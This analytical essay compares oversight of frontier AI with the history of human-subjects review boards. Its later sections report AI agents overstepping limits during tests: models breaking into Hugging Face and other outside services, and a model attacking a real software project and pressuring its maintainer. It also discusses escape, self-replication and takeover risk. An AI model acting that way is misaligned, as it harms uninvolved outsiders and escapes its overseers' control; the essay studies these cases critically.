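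Anthropic had announced only three of these cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth intrusion, from January. The company noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had good reason to want a complete list in July, but it found the fourth case only because it was preparing to share material with an outside reader.

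## What review boards achieved and where they failed

Since 1966, American scientists who want Public Health Service money for research on people have had to show their plans to a committee first. These review boards probably helped to end experiments like the ones in Brooklyn and Staten Island. But after sixty years nobody has measured how much harm they prevent, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the kind of harm that most worries AI developers.

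### Four steps from 1966 to 1991

By 1965 federal health officials had reasons to worry about experiments on people. The cancer-cell injections in Brooklyn, which the Public Health Service had partly funded, had ended in a lawsuit. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress had required consent in drug trials, but Senator Jacob Javits was concerned that the law didn't cover other research.

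That December, an advisory council recommended that the Service fund research on people only if the investigator's colleagues had reviewed it. William Stewart, the surgeon general, made this the Service's policy in February 1966 and widened it in July. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) required a committee at each institution to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how researchers would obtain consent, and the balance of risks and potential medical benefits before work began. After November 1, the Service would not consider an application for such research unless it had approved the institution's written promise to run these reviews.

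The reviewers could not have a stake in the project, but they could be the investigator's colleagues. This made them only partly independent, because their employer also wanted the grant.

Stewart extended similar rules to the Service's own research in October 1967. The Service was then running a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, that had followed hundreds of Black men, many with syphilis, since 1932 to record how the disease develops. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, recounts the study in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. So the agency that had introduced compulsory review spent almost five more years running a study that could hardly have met its own standards.

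The scandal led to several bills in 1973. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, Javits wanted to turn the existing policy into a regulation backed by law. Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted a separate federal agency with the kind of authority over research that the Securities and Exchange Commission has over securities trading. Congress didn't create that agency. The National Research Act of 1974 left review with the institutions, but required any that sought research money from what is now the Department of Health and Human Services to have a review board.

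The Act also created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to work out ethical guidelines. The commission made recommendations about prisoners, children and people in mental institutions, the groups researchers had used at Stateville and Willowbrook. Its best-known work, the *Belmont Report* (1978), named three principles. Respect for persons requires consent, and extra protection for people less able to decide for themselves. Beneficence requires limiting harm and increasing benefit, and justice requires sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. The report made no specific administrative recommendations and set no penalties. The commission asked the department to adopt it as policy.

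In 1991, HHS and other federal agencies replaced their separate regulations with one shared set, the Common Rule. No single scandal led to the change. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds the trials. Privately funded research that involves neither drugs nor medical devices can go without federal review altogether.

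The main penalty throughout has been the loss of federal money. The Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Protecting Future Human Subjects*, the government's response to the Advisory Committee, repeats the committee's finding that losing funding was generally the only punishment for failing to get consent from people who were not physically harmed. Researchers who break the FDA's rules can also face criminal charges.

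Losing federal money would be a disaster for a university, but this is unlikely to happen. The HHS office that enforces the Common Rule has three or four people working on compliance and aims for three or four routine inspections a year. According to GAO, more than 1,600 American organizations run boards that review HHS-supported research, so inspecting each once would take at least 400 years. In just over half of its routine inspections between 2010 and 2021, the office found that a board had broken the rules, but it imposed no restrictions as a result. Over the same period, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and restricted eight boards.

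### What a board does with a proposal

An investigator sends the board a written plan and a consent form. Some harmless research, such as anonymous surveys, is exempt, but under HHS guidance someone other than the investigator should decide whether a study qualifies. One experienced member can review a low-risk study. Anything riskier must go to a meeting of most of the board, including at least one member who isn't a scientist. The board must have at least five members, and none may review a study in which they have a conflicting interest.

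A review board can approve a study, reject it or demand changes. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they can't approve one it has rejected. That gives the board more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise.

Most of these steps test one of the five arguments, though nobody designed them with that list in mind.

| Step | What the board asks | Argument it tests |
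|---|---|---|
| Written submission | What exactly will happen to the subjects? | Secrecy |
| Meeting | Do people with no stake in the study find it acceptable? | Expert self-governance |
| Reducing risk | Could a safer procedure answer the same question? | Necessity |
| Counting risk | Which risks does the research itself add? | Inevitability |
| Weighing risk | Do the benefits and the knowledge gained justify the risk? | Necessity |
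| Choosing subjects | Are these people suitable, or just easy to get? | Necessity |
| Consent | Will subjects understand the risks, and can they refuse? | Secrecy and expert self-governance |
| Yearly review of riskier studies | Has anything changed since approval? | All of them |

Under the regulations, boards weighing a study's risks must leave out those of therapies that subjects would receive anyway. Saul Krugman might have welcomed this rule, since he argued that the Willowbrook children would have caught hepatitis anyway, but an infection that the state could have prevented is not a therapy. His choice of subjects would also have been a problem, because boards must make sure that researchers don't pick people for being available or easy to manipulate.

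No step in the review process deals with rivalry. A researcher could say that the knowledge is important because an enemy may get it first, but a hospital committee cannot check what the enemy is doing. The Advisory Committee therefore recommended that an independent panel of citizens and experts from outside government, all with security clearances, review secret research on people. It also wanted researchers to tell subjects who was sponsoring the work and that it was classified. The government agreed to these disclosures in principle, but allowed some low-risk studies to withhold the sponsor's name.

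### What the Advisory Committee found in the 1990s

Boards sometimes approved studies with unsound paperwork. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments read the documents for 125 research proposals, including consent forms that boards had approved. About 40% of the studies posed minimal risk, and most of those raised few concerns. Almost half of the riskier studies, or roughly 35, raised serious or moderate concerns. Jay Katz, a committee member who had also served on the government's Tuskegee panel, separately examined consent and had serious concerns about half of the riskier proposals he evaluated.

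The worst problems were in consent forms for patients who were unlikely to recover. Some implied more benefit than the research could offer, or contained little about how taking part would affect a patient's remaining life. The committee had only the documents, so it could not tell whether doctors gave a fairer account in person, or whether researchers with excellent forms treated people badly.

Research subjects seemed, if anything, to be better protected in radiation research than elsewhere. The committee thought this might be because a radiation safety committee also reviewed some of those studies. This is weak evidence that a second group with specialist knowledge can notice things that a general board misses.

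The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments surveyed 1,882 patients at cancer and heart clinics, 95% of those it approached, and compared their answers with medical records and other sources. It confirmed that 302 of the patients who said they had been in research were right, but it also found 69 research subjects among the patients who said they had never taken part. So almost one in five of the 371 confirmed subjects did not know they had taken part, though some may have agreed years earlier and forgotten. Even so, patients' awareness of being in research had improved greatly since the plutonium experiments.

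Patients mostly thought well of research. Only 5% had an unfavorable view of it, and 7% believed that subjects usually or always come under pressure to join. But 37% believed that patients in research are usually or always better off medically than similar patients outside it, and an optimistic consent form will easily mislead people who believe that.

Wording also affected how risky patients thought the research was. They thought a "medical experiment" was riskier than "medical research", and a "medical study" sounded safest. One said that "experiment" sounded almost like Frankenstein. A board can therefore approve a consent form in which every statement is true but the choice of noun makes people more likely to sign.

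### The fake device and the fake board

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the US Government Accountability Office tested the review system by trying to cheat it. Investigators invented a company, a researcher with forged credentials and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent their plan to three independent boards, meaning boards that don't belong to an institution that conducts or sponsors research.

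Two boards questioned the plan so closely that the investigators gave up. An employee of one later called it "junk", and a member of the other said it was the riskiest thing the board had ever seen. The third board unanimously approved the plan as "probably very safe". It had accepted a false statement that the FDA had already cleared the device, although a search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance.

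ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the third board as Coast IRB, which responded that it was reforming its reviews. Coast later closed.

The investigators also invented a review board and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. Because the trial was privately funded and did not involve an FDA-regulated product, the fake board could legally have approved the site without registering. HHS also accepted the fake board as the reviewer for the fake device company, which could then have applied for federal research money. Officials told GAO that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true.

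Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, and the investigators had picked ones that required relatively little paperwork. But the test showed that a rejected applicant can try another board, which is a weakness even if most boards are good. Suppose each board independently has a two-thirds chance of rejecting a dangerous plan. The chance that three boards all reject it is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so an applicant willing to try three boards has about a 70% chance of approval.

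### Boards that charge for review

Companies that run independent boards earn money from reviews, and an applicant who dislikes one board can take its business to another. These boards reviewed 25% of the experimental drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the 2021 share, or roughly 44% of the total.

Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that profit and speed might distract independent review boards from the risks to subjects. The FDA found its most serious category of violation in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of its inspections of all boards. The difference is small, and inspectors mostly check whether a board keeps proper minutes and follows its procedures. GAO didn't find evidence that independent boards protect subjects less well.

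University boards also have conflicts of interest, because the university wants the research grant. A 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions found that a quarter of those with a conflict of interest had voted on a study related to it. Some independent firms keep sales staff out of board meetings and forbid board members to own company shares, and some universities keep the people who raise research money off the board.

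### Deaths in approved studies

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a gene meant to correct a rare liver disorder. He had been controlling the disorder with drugs and diet. The trial was testing safety, so he could not expect to benefit. A review board had approved the trial. Federal investigators later found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and that the consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a related treatment.

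Kutz describes another death, in a 2002 trial of an antipsychotic drug in Texas. A 47-year-old man had fever, severe diarrhea and kidney failure over 22 days before his heart stopped. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the review board had not made sure that subjects heard about them. The lead researcher had repeatedly left the trial to a man not licensed to practice medicine in the United States.

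In Texas, the board made mistakes both before and after approval. In Gelsinger's case, much of the trouble came after approval, when the board depended on the researchers to report what was happening. Some boards visit research sites, but others expect the sponsor to report problems. We can't estimate from these two deaths how often approved research kills people, since more than 21,000 American studies were recruiting subjects in October 2022.

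### What delay costs

Other critics think boards do too much. Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the system does more harm than good, because researchers seldom injure anyone and boards delay or spoil valuable studies. Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, makes a similar case in *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023).

A study of infections in Michigan hospitals is a good example for critics of review boards. Intensive care units adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters, and infections fell by about two-thirds. In 2007 federal officials objected that the project should have had full board review, and the researchers stopped collecting data for several months. The checklist listed precautions doctors already knew they should take, so it is hard to see how the interruption protected anyone.

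Multiplying the length of a delay by the number of lives a treatment saves per year gives an estimate of the deaths the delay causes. Two boards belonging to research institutions told GAO that they took about 18 weeks to approve a study, and two independent boards said they took about three. If a treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, the extra 15 weeks would lead to about 2,900 deaths. If only one trial in ten leads to such a treatment, the average is still about 290 deaths per trial. A first trial of a drug may have fewer than 100 subjects, so even a board that saved every subject's life would prevent fewer deaths than its delay caused.

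The result depends heavily on how many lives the treatment would save. If it would save only 100 a year, the average number of lives lost to delay falls to about three per trial, and a careful board might well prevent that many deaths. The calculation also assumes that the board causes the delay, but researchers may be waiting for money or contracts at the same time.

Defenders can reply that slow review is a reason to speed boards up, not to abolish them. The government already tried to speed them up in its 2017 revision of the Common Rule, which exempted more low-risk research and ended yearly review of some studies. Since 2020, most federally funded studies at several American sites have needed only one board. Defenders can also point out that trials need volunteers, who may be harder to find if people stop trusting researchers. Saving future patients also cannot make up for deceiving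 present ones, for the reason Andrew Ivy gave at Nuremberg when he refused to trade five lives for five hundred.

These are good replies, but the first has a drawback. Experts suspect the fastest boards of being too easy on their clients, and nobody knows whether speed makes their reviews worse.

### Sixty years without a measurement

The HHS inspector general recommended work on performance measures for review boards in 1998, and a presidential commission made a similar recommendation in 2011. In 2023, GAO found that neither HHS's research protection office nor the FDA had assessed how well boards protect people. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* calls research on this question long overdue.

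HHS then consulted experts, who discussed four possible approaches at a public meeting in October 2024. GAO reported that, as of December 2025, the department had not adopted a new approach. GAO still marked its recommendation as implemented because it had asked mainly for the discussion. Staff cuts have slowed HHS's work on inspections and on basic data about how many studies each board reviews.

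Measuring a board's effect is difficult because a board succeeds when an injury doesn't happen, and the investigator, the sponsor and the hospital may also have helped to prevent it. Officials considered a national database of injuries and illnesses among research subjects, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the numbers would be comparable. A more promising method is to repeat GAO's undercover test with a proper sample, sending the same flawed plan to many boards and counting how many notice the flaws.

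The Advisory Committee found "significant advances" in the protection of subjects since the 1940s and 1950s, along with serious deficiencies. It is unclear how much of the improvement the boards caused, because lawsuits, newspaper exposés and changing medical opinion came in the same decades. The boards probably deserve some of the credit. A doctor who wanted to inject patients with plutonium today would first have to describe the plan in writing to at least five people, and most boards would probably refuse.

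### The harm that boards must leave out

Review boards protect the people in a study. Under the Common Rule, they should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy (Justice Department version, in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations).

This limit is defensible. A few doctors and a local minister can judge whether a consent form is honest, but they have no special ability to predict what society will do with a discovery. If they could reject a study because they disliked its likely political effects, they might suppress useful work on drugs, crime or race. The limit would have made sense for the plutonium injections too, because a board could have protected Ebb Cade without deciding whether the United States should build atomic bombs.

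However, the same passage requires boards to weigh risks against the importance of the knowledge that the research may produce. A board can therefore count the value of a discovery in a study's favor, but can't consider the damage that people might later do with it.

In most medical research, it does little harm for a board to consider only the risks to subjects, because they bear most of the danger and the knowledge is usually harmless. In AI development, the loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism that Dario Amodei fears would mostly hurt people who had never taken part in a study. Training a model usually involves no research subjects, so it doesn't come before a board. Some AI research does involve people, as when volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help to show whether it could assist in making a weapon. The board's job is then to protect the volunteers, and if the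 study also taught somebody how to make models more dangerous, the board's rules would require it to disregard that.

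## Where the comparison breaks down

No review board has to approve the release of a chatbot, because a product launch doesn't count as research on people. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, data governance scholar Linnet Taylor argues that technology companies now experiment on the public all the time. She calls generative AI an extreme case because nobody has to consider the possible harm beforehand. Medicine got the Nuremberg Code and the Belmont Report after its scandals, and she wants regulators to widen the definition of an experiment so that AI gets something comparable.

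Some of Taylor's examples closely resemble the older cases. Firms have tested biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, whose residents are in a poor position to refuse. Her examples for generative AI are milder and more scattered, such as students cheating with ChatGPT and lawyers filing briefs that cite invented cases. Taylor points out that software companies release unfinished products on purpose and watch what people do with them. This makes their releases more like experiments than a carmaker's sales are, although carmakers also learn from their customers. Some of the people affected, such as a litigant whose opponent cites an invented case, also never chose to try the product.

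Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, is more concerned with the worst case. He imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge begins to open ahead, and the driver asks whether to try jumping the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, but notes three differences: nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the people at risk are not asked, as the passengers were.

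Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The difference about asking clearly does, but the one about stakes is less clear, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than five minutes. An unknown probability could be lower than 1% as well as higher, though he reasonably wants developers to show that it is low before they release anything.

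Taylor and Häggström both have a point about consent, but frontier AI differs from mid-century research abuse in at least five ways.

| | Mid-century experiments | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Identifiable people, often in institutions | Everyone, including the developers |
| Kind of harm | Deliberate exposure to a substance or disease | The gravest harms are possible and in the future |
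| Stopping | Researchers could end the experiment | A technology that has spread may be impossible to withdraw |
| Warnings | Investigators seldom publicized the danger | Company leaders publicize it and ask for regulation |
| Who oversees the people in charge | Agencies, universities and hospitals | Mostly investors |

### A risk to everyone

Chester Southam could have told each of his 22 patients in Brooklyn what was in the syringe, but nobody can speak to eight billion people individually. Even if somebody could, Häggström explains, medical consent would not work at that scale. If everyone had a veto, no large engineering project would ever go ahead, but without one nobody could opt out, so the arrangement would not be informed consent. He wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

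A vote is a much weaker protection than a patient's right to refuse. A patient can refuse for any reason, but a voter who loses an election has to live with the result. The same problem arose in the mid-century when the government released radiation into the environment, since individual consent could not apply there either. Those releases are probably a closer match for AI than anything done on a hospital ward, although they affected particular places and not the whole world.

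A risk can also be tiny for each person but enormous in total. Suppose releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be a thousandth of the Advisory Committee's threshold of one extra cancer per 1,000 people. A review board that looked only at individual risk might approve the release with little discussion. But one-millionth of eight billion is 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms.

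He doesn't need it to be decisive, since he puts the actual risk from continued AI development well into double-digit percentages. In 2023 Dario Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25%. At that level, each person faces far more danger than in most of the radiation experiments, and the puzzle about tiny probabilities no longer applies.

The developers would die in an AI catastrophe too, and this counts in their favor. Southam refused to take "even the little risk" of injecting himself, but nobody at an AI company can exempt himself from human extinction. The Nuremberg Code's fifth rule leaves a possible exception for very dangerous experiments in which the physicians are also subjects. The developers' willingness to share the risk is good evidence that they think it is worth taking, but it doesn't show that the other people exposed to it agree.

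People who think carefully about the danger also disagree widely about how much of it to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2% because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If each release independently had a 2% chance of ending the world, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

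The true figure might be better than that, because the risks of successive models probably aren't independent. If one model turns out to be safe, that is some evidence that the next one built the same way will be safe too, but it is weak evidence if the next one is far more capable.

### Two tests that reached outsiders

Some of the risk falls on particular organizations rather than on the whole world. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company uninvolved in the test. A week later, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that Hugging Face was not the only victim. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

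The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. AISI (2026) reports that models took unsanctioned actions against "real people not involved in the evaluation". In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

AI testing has already affected identifiable outsiders. In one respect they were worse off than the Stateville prisoners, who at least signed something. The software maintainer didn't know a test was taking place, and the people running it didn't know it had reached him or anyone else. But nobody chose these outsiders for being easy to use, as researchers chose the children in the Ohio home, and the damage was far smaller. They were more like neighbors of a chemistry laboratory after an explosion breaks their windows.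 The neighbors can fairly complain that the laboratory was careless, but not that it experimented on them.

It also matters that one of the two tests belonged to a government institute whose job is to find such dangers. Moving a test out of the company protects bystanders only if the new tester can contain the model better.

### Deliberate exposure and uncertain harm

Saul Krugman fed hepatitis virus to children because he wanted some of them to become infected. No AI company wants its models to attack strangers, let alone kill everybody. This moral difference makes "abuse" a poor fit for most of what AI companies do.

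The difference in intent is smaller than it looks, because many mid-century investigators didn't want to injure anyone either. Southam thought the cancer cells would do no harm. The doctors who injected plutonium mostly looked for patients who would not live long enough to develop cancer from it. The CIA did not plan Frank Olson's death. These men deliberately exposed people to something and hoped nothing bad would happen, and a company that releases a model it considers somewhat dangerous is doing much the same.

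In California's lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

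No court has decided whether Bonta is right. Pusateri may have a fair complaint about being singled out, but his reply does little to show that OpenAI couldn't have foreseen the problem. If every major lab had identified it before July, OpenAI could have planned for it. If they identified it only afterwards, his case is stronger.

Krugman could estimate how sick a child would get because hepatitis was all around him, but nobody has seen the gravest harms feared from AI. The nearest precedent may be from 1945, when physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the first nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely. Three of them studied the question, and their report (dated 1946, a year after the test) still called further work "highly desirable". Häggström notes a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4, which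 concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that "further research is needed".

The first atomic test didn't ignite the atmosphere, and GPT-4 didn't escape, but neither outcome shows that the people in charge had enough evidence of safety when they went ahead. They could never have had complete proof, so their lack of certainty can't be the whole objection. It is more useful to ask how much evidence they should have needed before risking a harm that large, and who should have decided.

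Some of the predicted harms are near enough to check. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a more capable but equally misdirected swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, with potential damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Critics will have a reason to discount his warnings if models can't do anything of the kind by then, but if they can, it will be little comfort that the harm is still in the future.

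### What can be stopped

Mid-century investigators could end an experiment whenever they liked, though the harm to its subjects sometimes continued. Albert Stevens carried plutonium in his bones for twenty years, and hepatitis B can last for life. But Stevens's plutonium did not spread to other people, and closing the study meant that no more patients would be injected with it.

A company can correct or withdraw an AI model that runs only on its own computers, whereas no doctor could undo what was done to Stevens. But the company can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because other people will have copies, and it can't make competitors forget a training method. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who argue that even nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to publicly releasing a capability that anybody can use and improve.

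Individuals also find it increasingly hard to opt out of AI. Taylor observes that developers are building generative AI into the base layers of other software, so that the rest of us would struggle to avoid it. A patient could refuse a second injection, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for somebody whose bank, employer and doctor all use AI. Of the five differences, this one most clearly makes the AI case harder. Misjudging a study of twenty people is terrible for those twenty, but the study ends. A technology can keep spreading after release, so much of the protection has to come before it.

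### People who warn about their own work

Amodei and several other AI leaders tell the public that their own products may become catastrophically dangerous, and some ask for laws. By contrast, none of the investigators at Willowbrook or in Brooklyn asked Congress to regulate them. Even Henry Beecher, who did as much as anyone to expose unethical experiments, opposed the Army's plan to write consent rules into his research contracts.

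One explanation for AI companies' warnings is that they are advertising. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball says the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Others think the companies want to distract people from present harms, or to get rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks all of these theories are plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full-time. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars,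 because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives".

The survey alone doesn't refute Ball, since academics read the news and may have picked up their fears from the industry. Amodei's early warnings are stronger evidence. Alexander found a 62-page record of a discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence. At the time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. By 2017 he was an ordinary employee at OpenAI and was worrying on a podcast about an arms race between developers. He didn't invent the danger to sell Claude. People with AI companies to promote don't always warn of danger, either. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, runs a company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

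Karpf mostly grants this. He believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. He objects that the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also complains that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by making competitors adopt tests it already runs.

Karpf wrote that in September, and Anthropic has since delayed a training run and paused some releases, presumably at some cost. It still went ahead with the share sale. A rule can also benefit both its author and everyone else, so the complaint about benefits proves less than Karpf suggests. But his main objection is that even a completely sincere person running an AI company should not be the one to decide how much danger the rest of us accept, and that doesn't depend on any of this. Amodei at least partly agrees,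 since he writes in his essay that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

Alexander's own evidence supports Karpf here, because it shows that OpenAI raced other AI developers even though it had sincere and worried people in senior positions. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley showed the executives a plan to prevent an arms race by forming a coalition of AI developers. As Hedley remembers it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander describes years of conflict between Amodei's faction and Brockman's, which Brockman usually won.

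A warning also makes the warner's own position harder to defend. Southam could say, mostly truthfully, that he saw no real danger. Someone who tells the public that there is a 10 to 25% chance of disaster has been more honest, but can't later claim that he didn't know. Häggström lists possible explanations for why such people continue, including the belief that somebody else would do it, distrust of rival companies, confidence in their own abilities, and market pressure. He adds that explaining behavior doesn't excuse it. Amodei would say that he also has a justification. Whether he does depends on the arguments about rivals and benefits, however sincere he is.

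### Answering to investors

Mid-century investigators wanted grants, promotions and fame, but nobody's pension depended on whether Krugman finished his study. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) thinks money most separates AI from earlier dangerous projects. He describes the technology as fueled by "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He also cites Esteban Actis's remark that halting the atomic bomb project in 1942 would not have affected the American economy, but halting the AI boom now would bring it down.

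Actis may be exaggerating, and a slowdown is not the same as a halt. But if he is even partly right, governments have their own reason to avoid stopping AI, and a regulator who is certain that a model is dangerous would still face pressure to allow it. The surgeon general did not face that pressure in 1966, because requiring review committees annoyed some professors but would not have caused a recession.

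Investors are also a narrow group for AI companies to answer to. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She writes that Altman and Amodei can't kill millions of people in half an hour, but they do individually decide to release models that could eventually harm millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with giving that much power even to a president elected by voters.

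However, the mid-century record gives little support for government control. The CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission answered to elected officials in theory, but used secrecy to ensure that those officials seldom had to consider the research. A company is in some ways easier to hold accountable. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones. MKULTRA had no profits to give up, and Frank Olson's family could hardly sue over a drug they didn't know he had been given.

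### How much a familiar argument proves

An AI company could defend itself in exactly the words the CIA used and still be right. Whether a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous depends on China and on AI, not on the CIA's mistakes about Soviet truth drugs. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy.

People have also used the same arguments to defend excellent projects. The Committee on Medical Research, which paid for dysentery experiments on institutionalized children, also backed the wartime mass production of penicillin. The reason given for both was that the troops needed them. The need was real, and it justified producing penicillin but not experimenting on the children.

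Still, we can probably learn something from the history, and a hypothetical example shows how much that might be. Suppose that 20 of 100 risky projects are harmful and 80 are acceptable, and that people use the necessity argument to defend 90% of the harmful ones and 60% of the acceptable ones.

| | Argument used | Argument not used | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful projects | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable projects | 48 | 32 | 80 |
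| All projects | 66 | 34 | 100 |

If you hear the argument and know nothing else about the project, it could be any of the 66 projects for which someone makes that argument. Of those, 18 are harmful, so the chance that this one is harmful is 18/66, or about 27%, up from 20% before you heard the argument. That increase is only a reason to look a little more closely.

The five arguments aren't independent, so repeating the step for each one overstates the chance of harm. Multiplying the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, five times would raise them from 1:4 to about 1.9:1, which is a 65% chance of harm. But Amodei used most of the arguments in one sentence, and people who defend a big project tend to use every argument available. If anybody who offers one always offers the other four, hearing all five gives you no more evidence than hearing one, and the chance of harm is still 27%.

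The result also depends heavily on the 60%, which nobody seems to have measured. If people defended only 10% of acceptable projects in this way, the chance of harm would be 18/26, or 69%. If they defended 90%, hearing the argument wouldn't change the estimate. Histories of research abuse can't supply this number, because historians choose cases that went wrong, much as Beecher did for his list. Somebody would have to go through the records of acceptable projects and count how many were defended this way.

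People's conduct can be much stronger evidence than their justifications. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects are harmful, and that people carried on unchanged after learning that their main reason was false in half of the harmful projects but only 5% of the acceptable ones. That would be 10 harmful projects and 4 acceptable ones, so learning that people had carried on this way would raise the chance that a project was harmful from 20% to 71%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why the CIA's failure to respond to Hinkle and Wolff is stronger evidence against MKULTRA than anything Richard Helms wrote to defend it.

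### The Manhattan Project as a rival comparison

Many people prefer to compare AI with the atomic bomb. Gibbons thinks this comparison has won out over at least fifty others. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) starts in 1939, when physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to build a nuclear weapon before Germany did. Posner writes that the project's scientists worried about the bomb almost from the start but "felt impotent" to limit it. He sees AI engineers in a similar position today, racing to build AI while raising alarms about it.

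The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to AI than Willowbrook in several ways. It threatened whole populations, its builders were afraid of it, and a real enemy might have built it first. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) collects the builders' reasons from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and finds them "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, recalled that when he realized in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "inevitable", he started taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking every night 28 years later.

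The best of these arguments is in a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in Britain in 1940. They warned that an atomic bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also argued that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would protect against it, and that the best answer would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon.

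That is a good argument for having a bomb to deter Germany, but not for dropping one on anybody else. The German threat got the project started, but Germany surrendered in May 1945, before the project tested its first bomb in July and the United States used two against Japan in August. People still argue about whether those attacks shortened the war and saved lives. They may have, but that is a different reason and needs different evidence.

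Posner's scientists may have been less powerless than they felt. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) mainly argues that scientists have considerable influence and agency, and therefore a heavy moral responsibility. Two physicists helped to start the Manhattan Project by writing to President Roosevelt, which is good evidence of that influence, but it is less clear that two physicists could have stopped the project in 1945. If AI is similar, researchers have the most influence before a project has its own budget, buildings and momentum, and the leading AI companies passed that point some time ago.

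The comparison also fails because the Manhattan Project was a secret government program to build a weapon. It had no customers, shareholders or product for the public, whereas AI companies sell a general-purpose technology that may also cure diseases. People can also use the bomb comparison to support opposite policies. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both meant the comparison as encouragement, whereas nobody has proposed Willowbrook as a model to follow.

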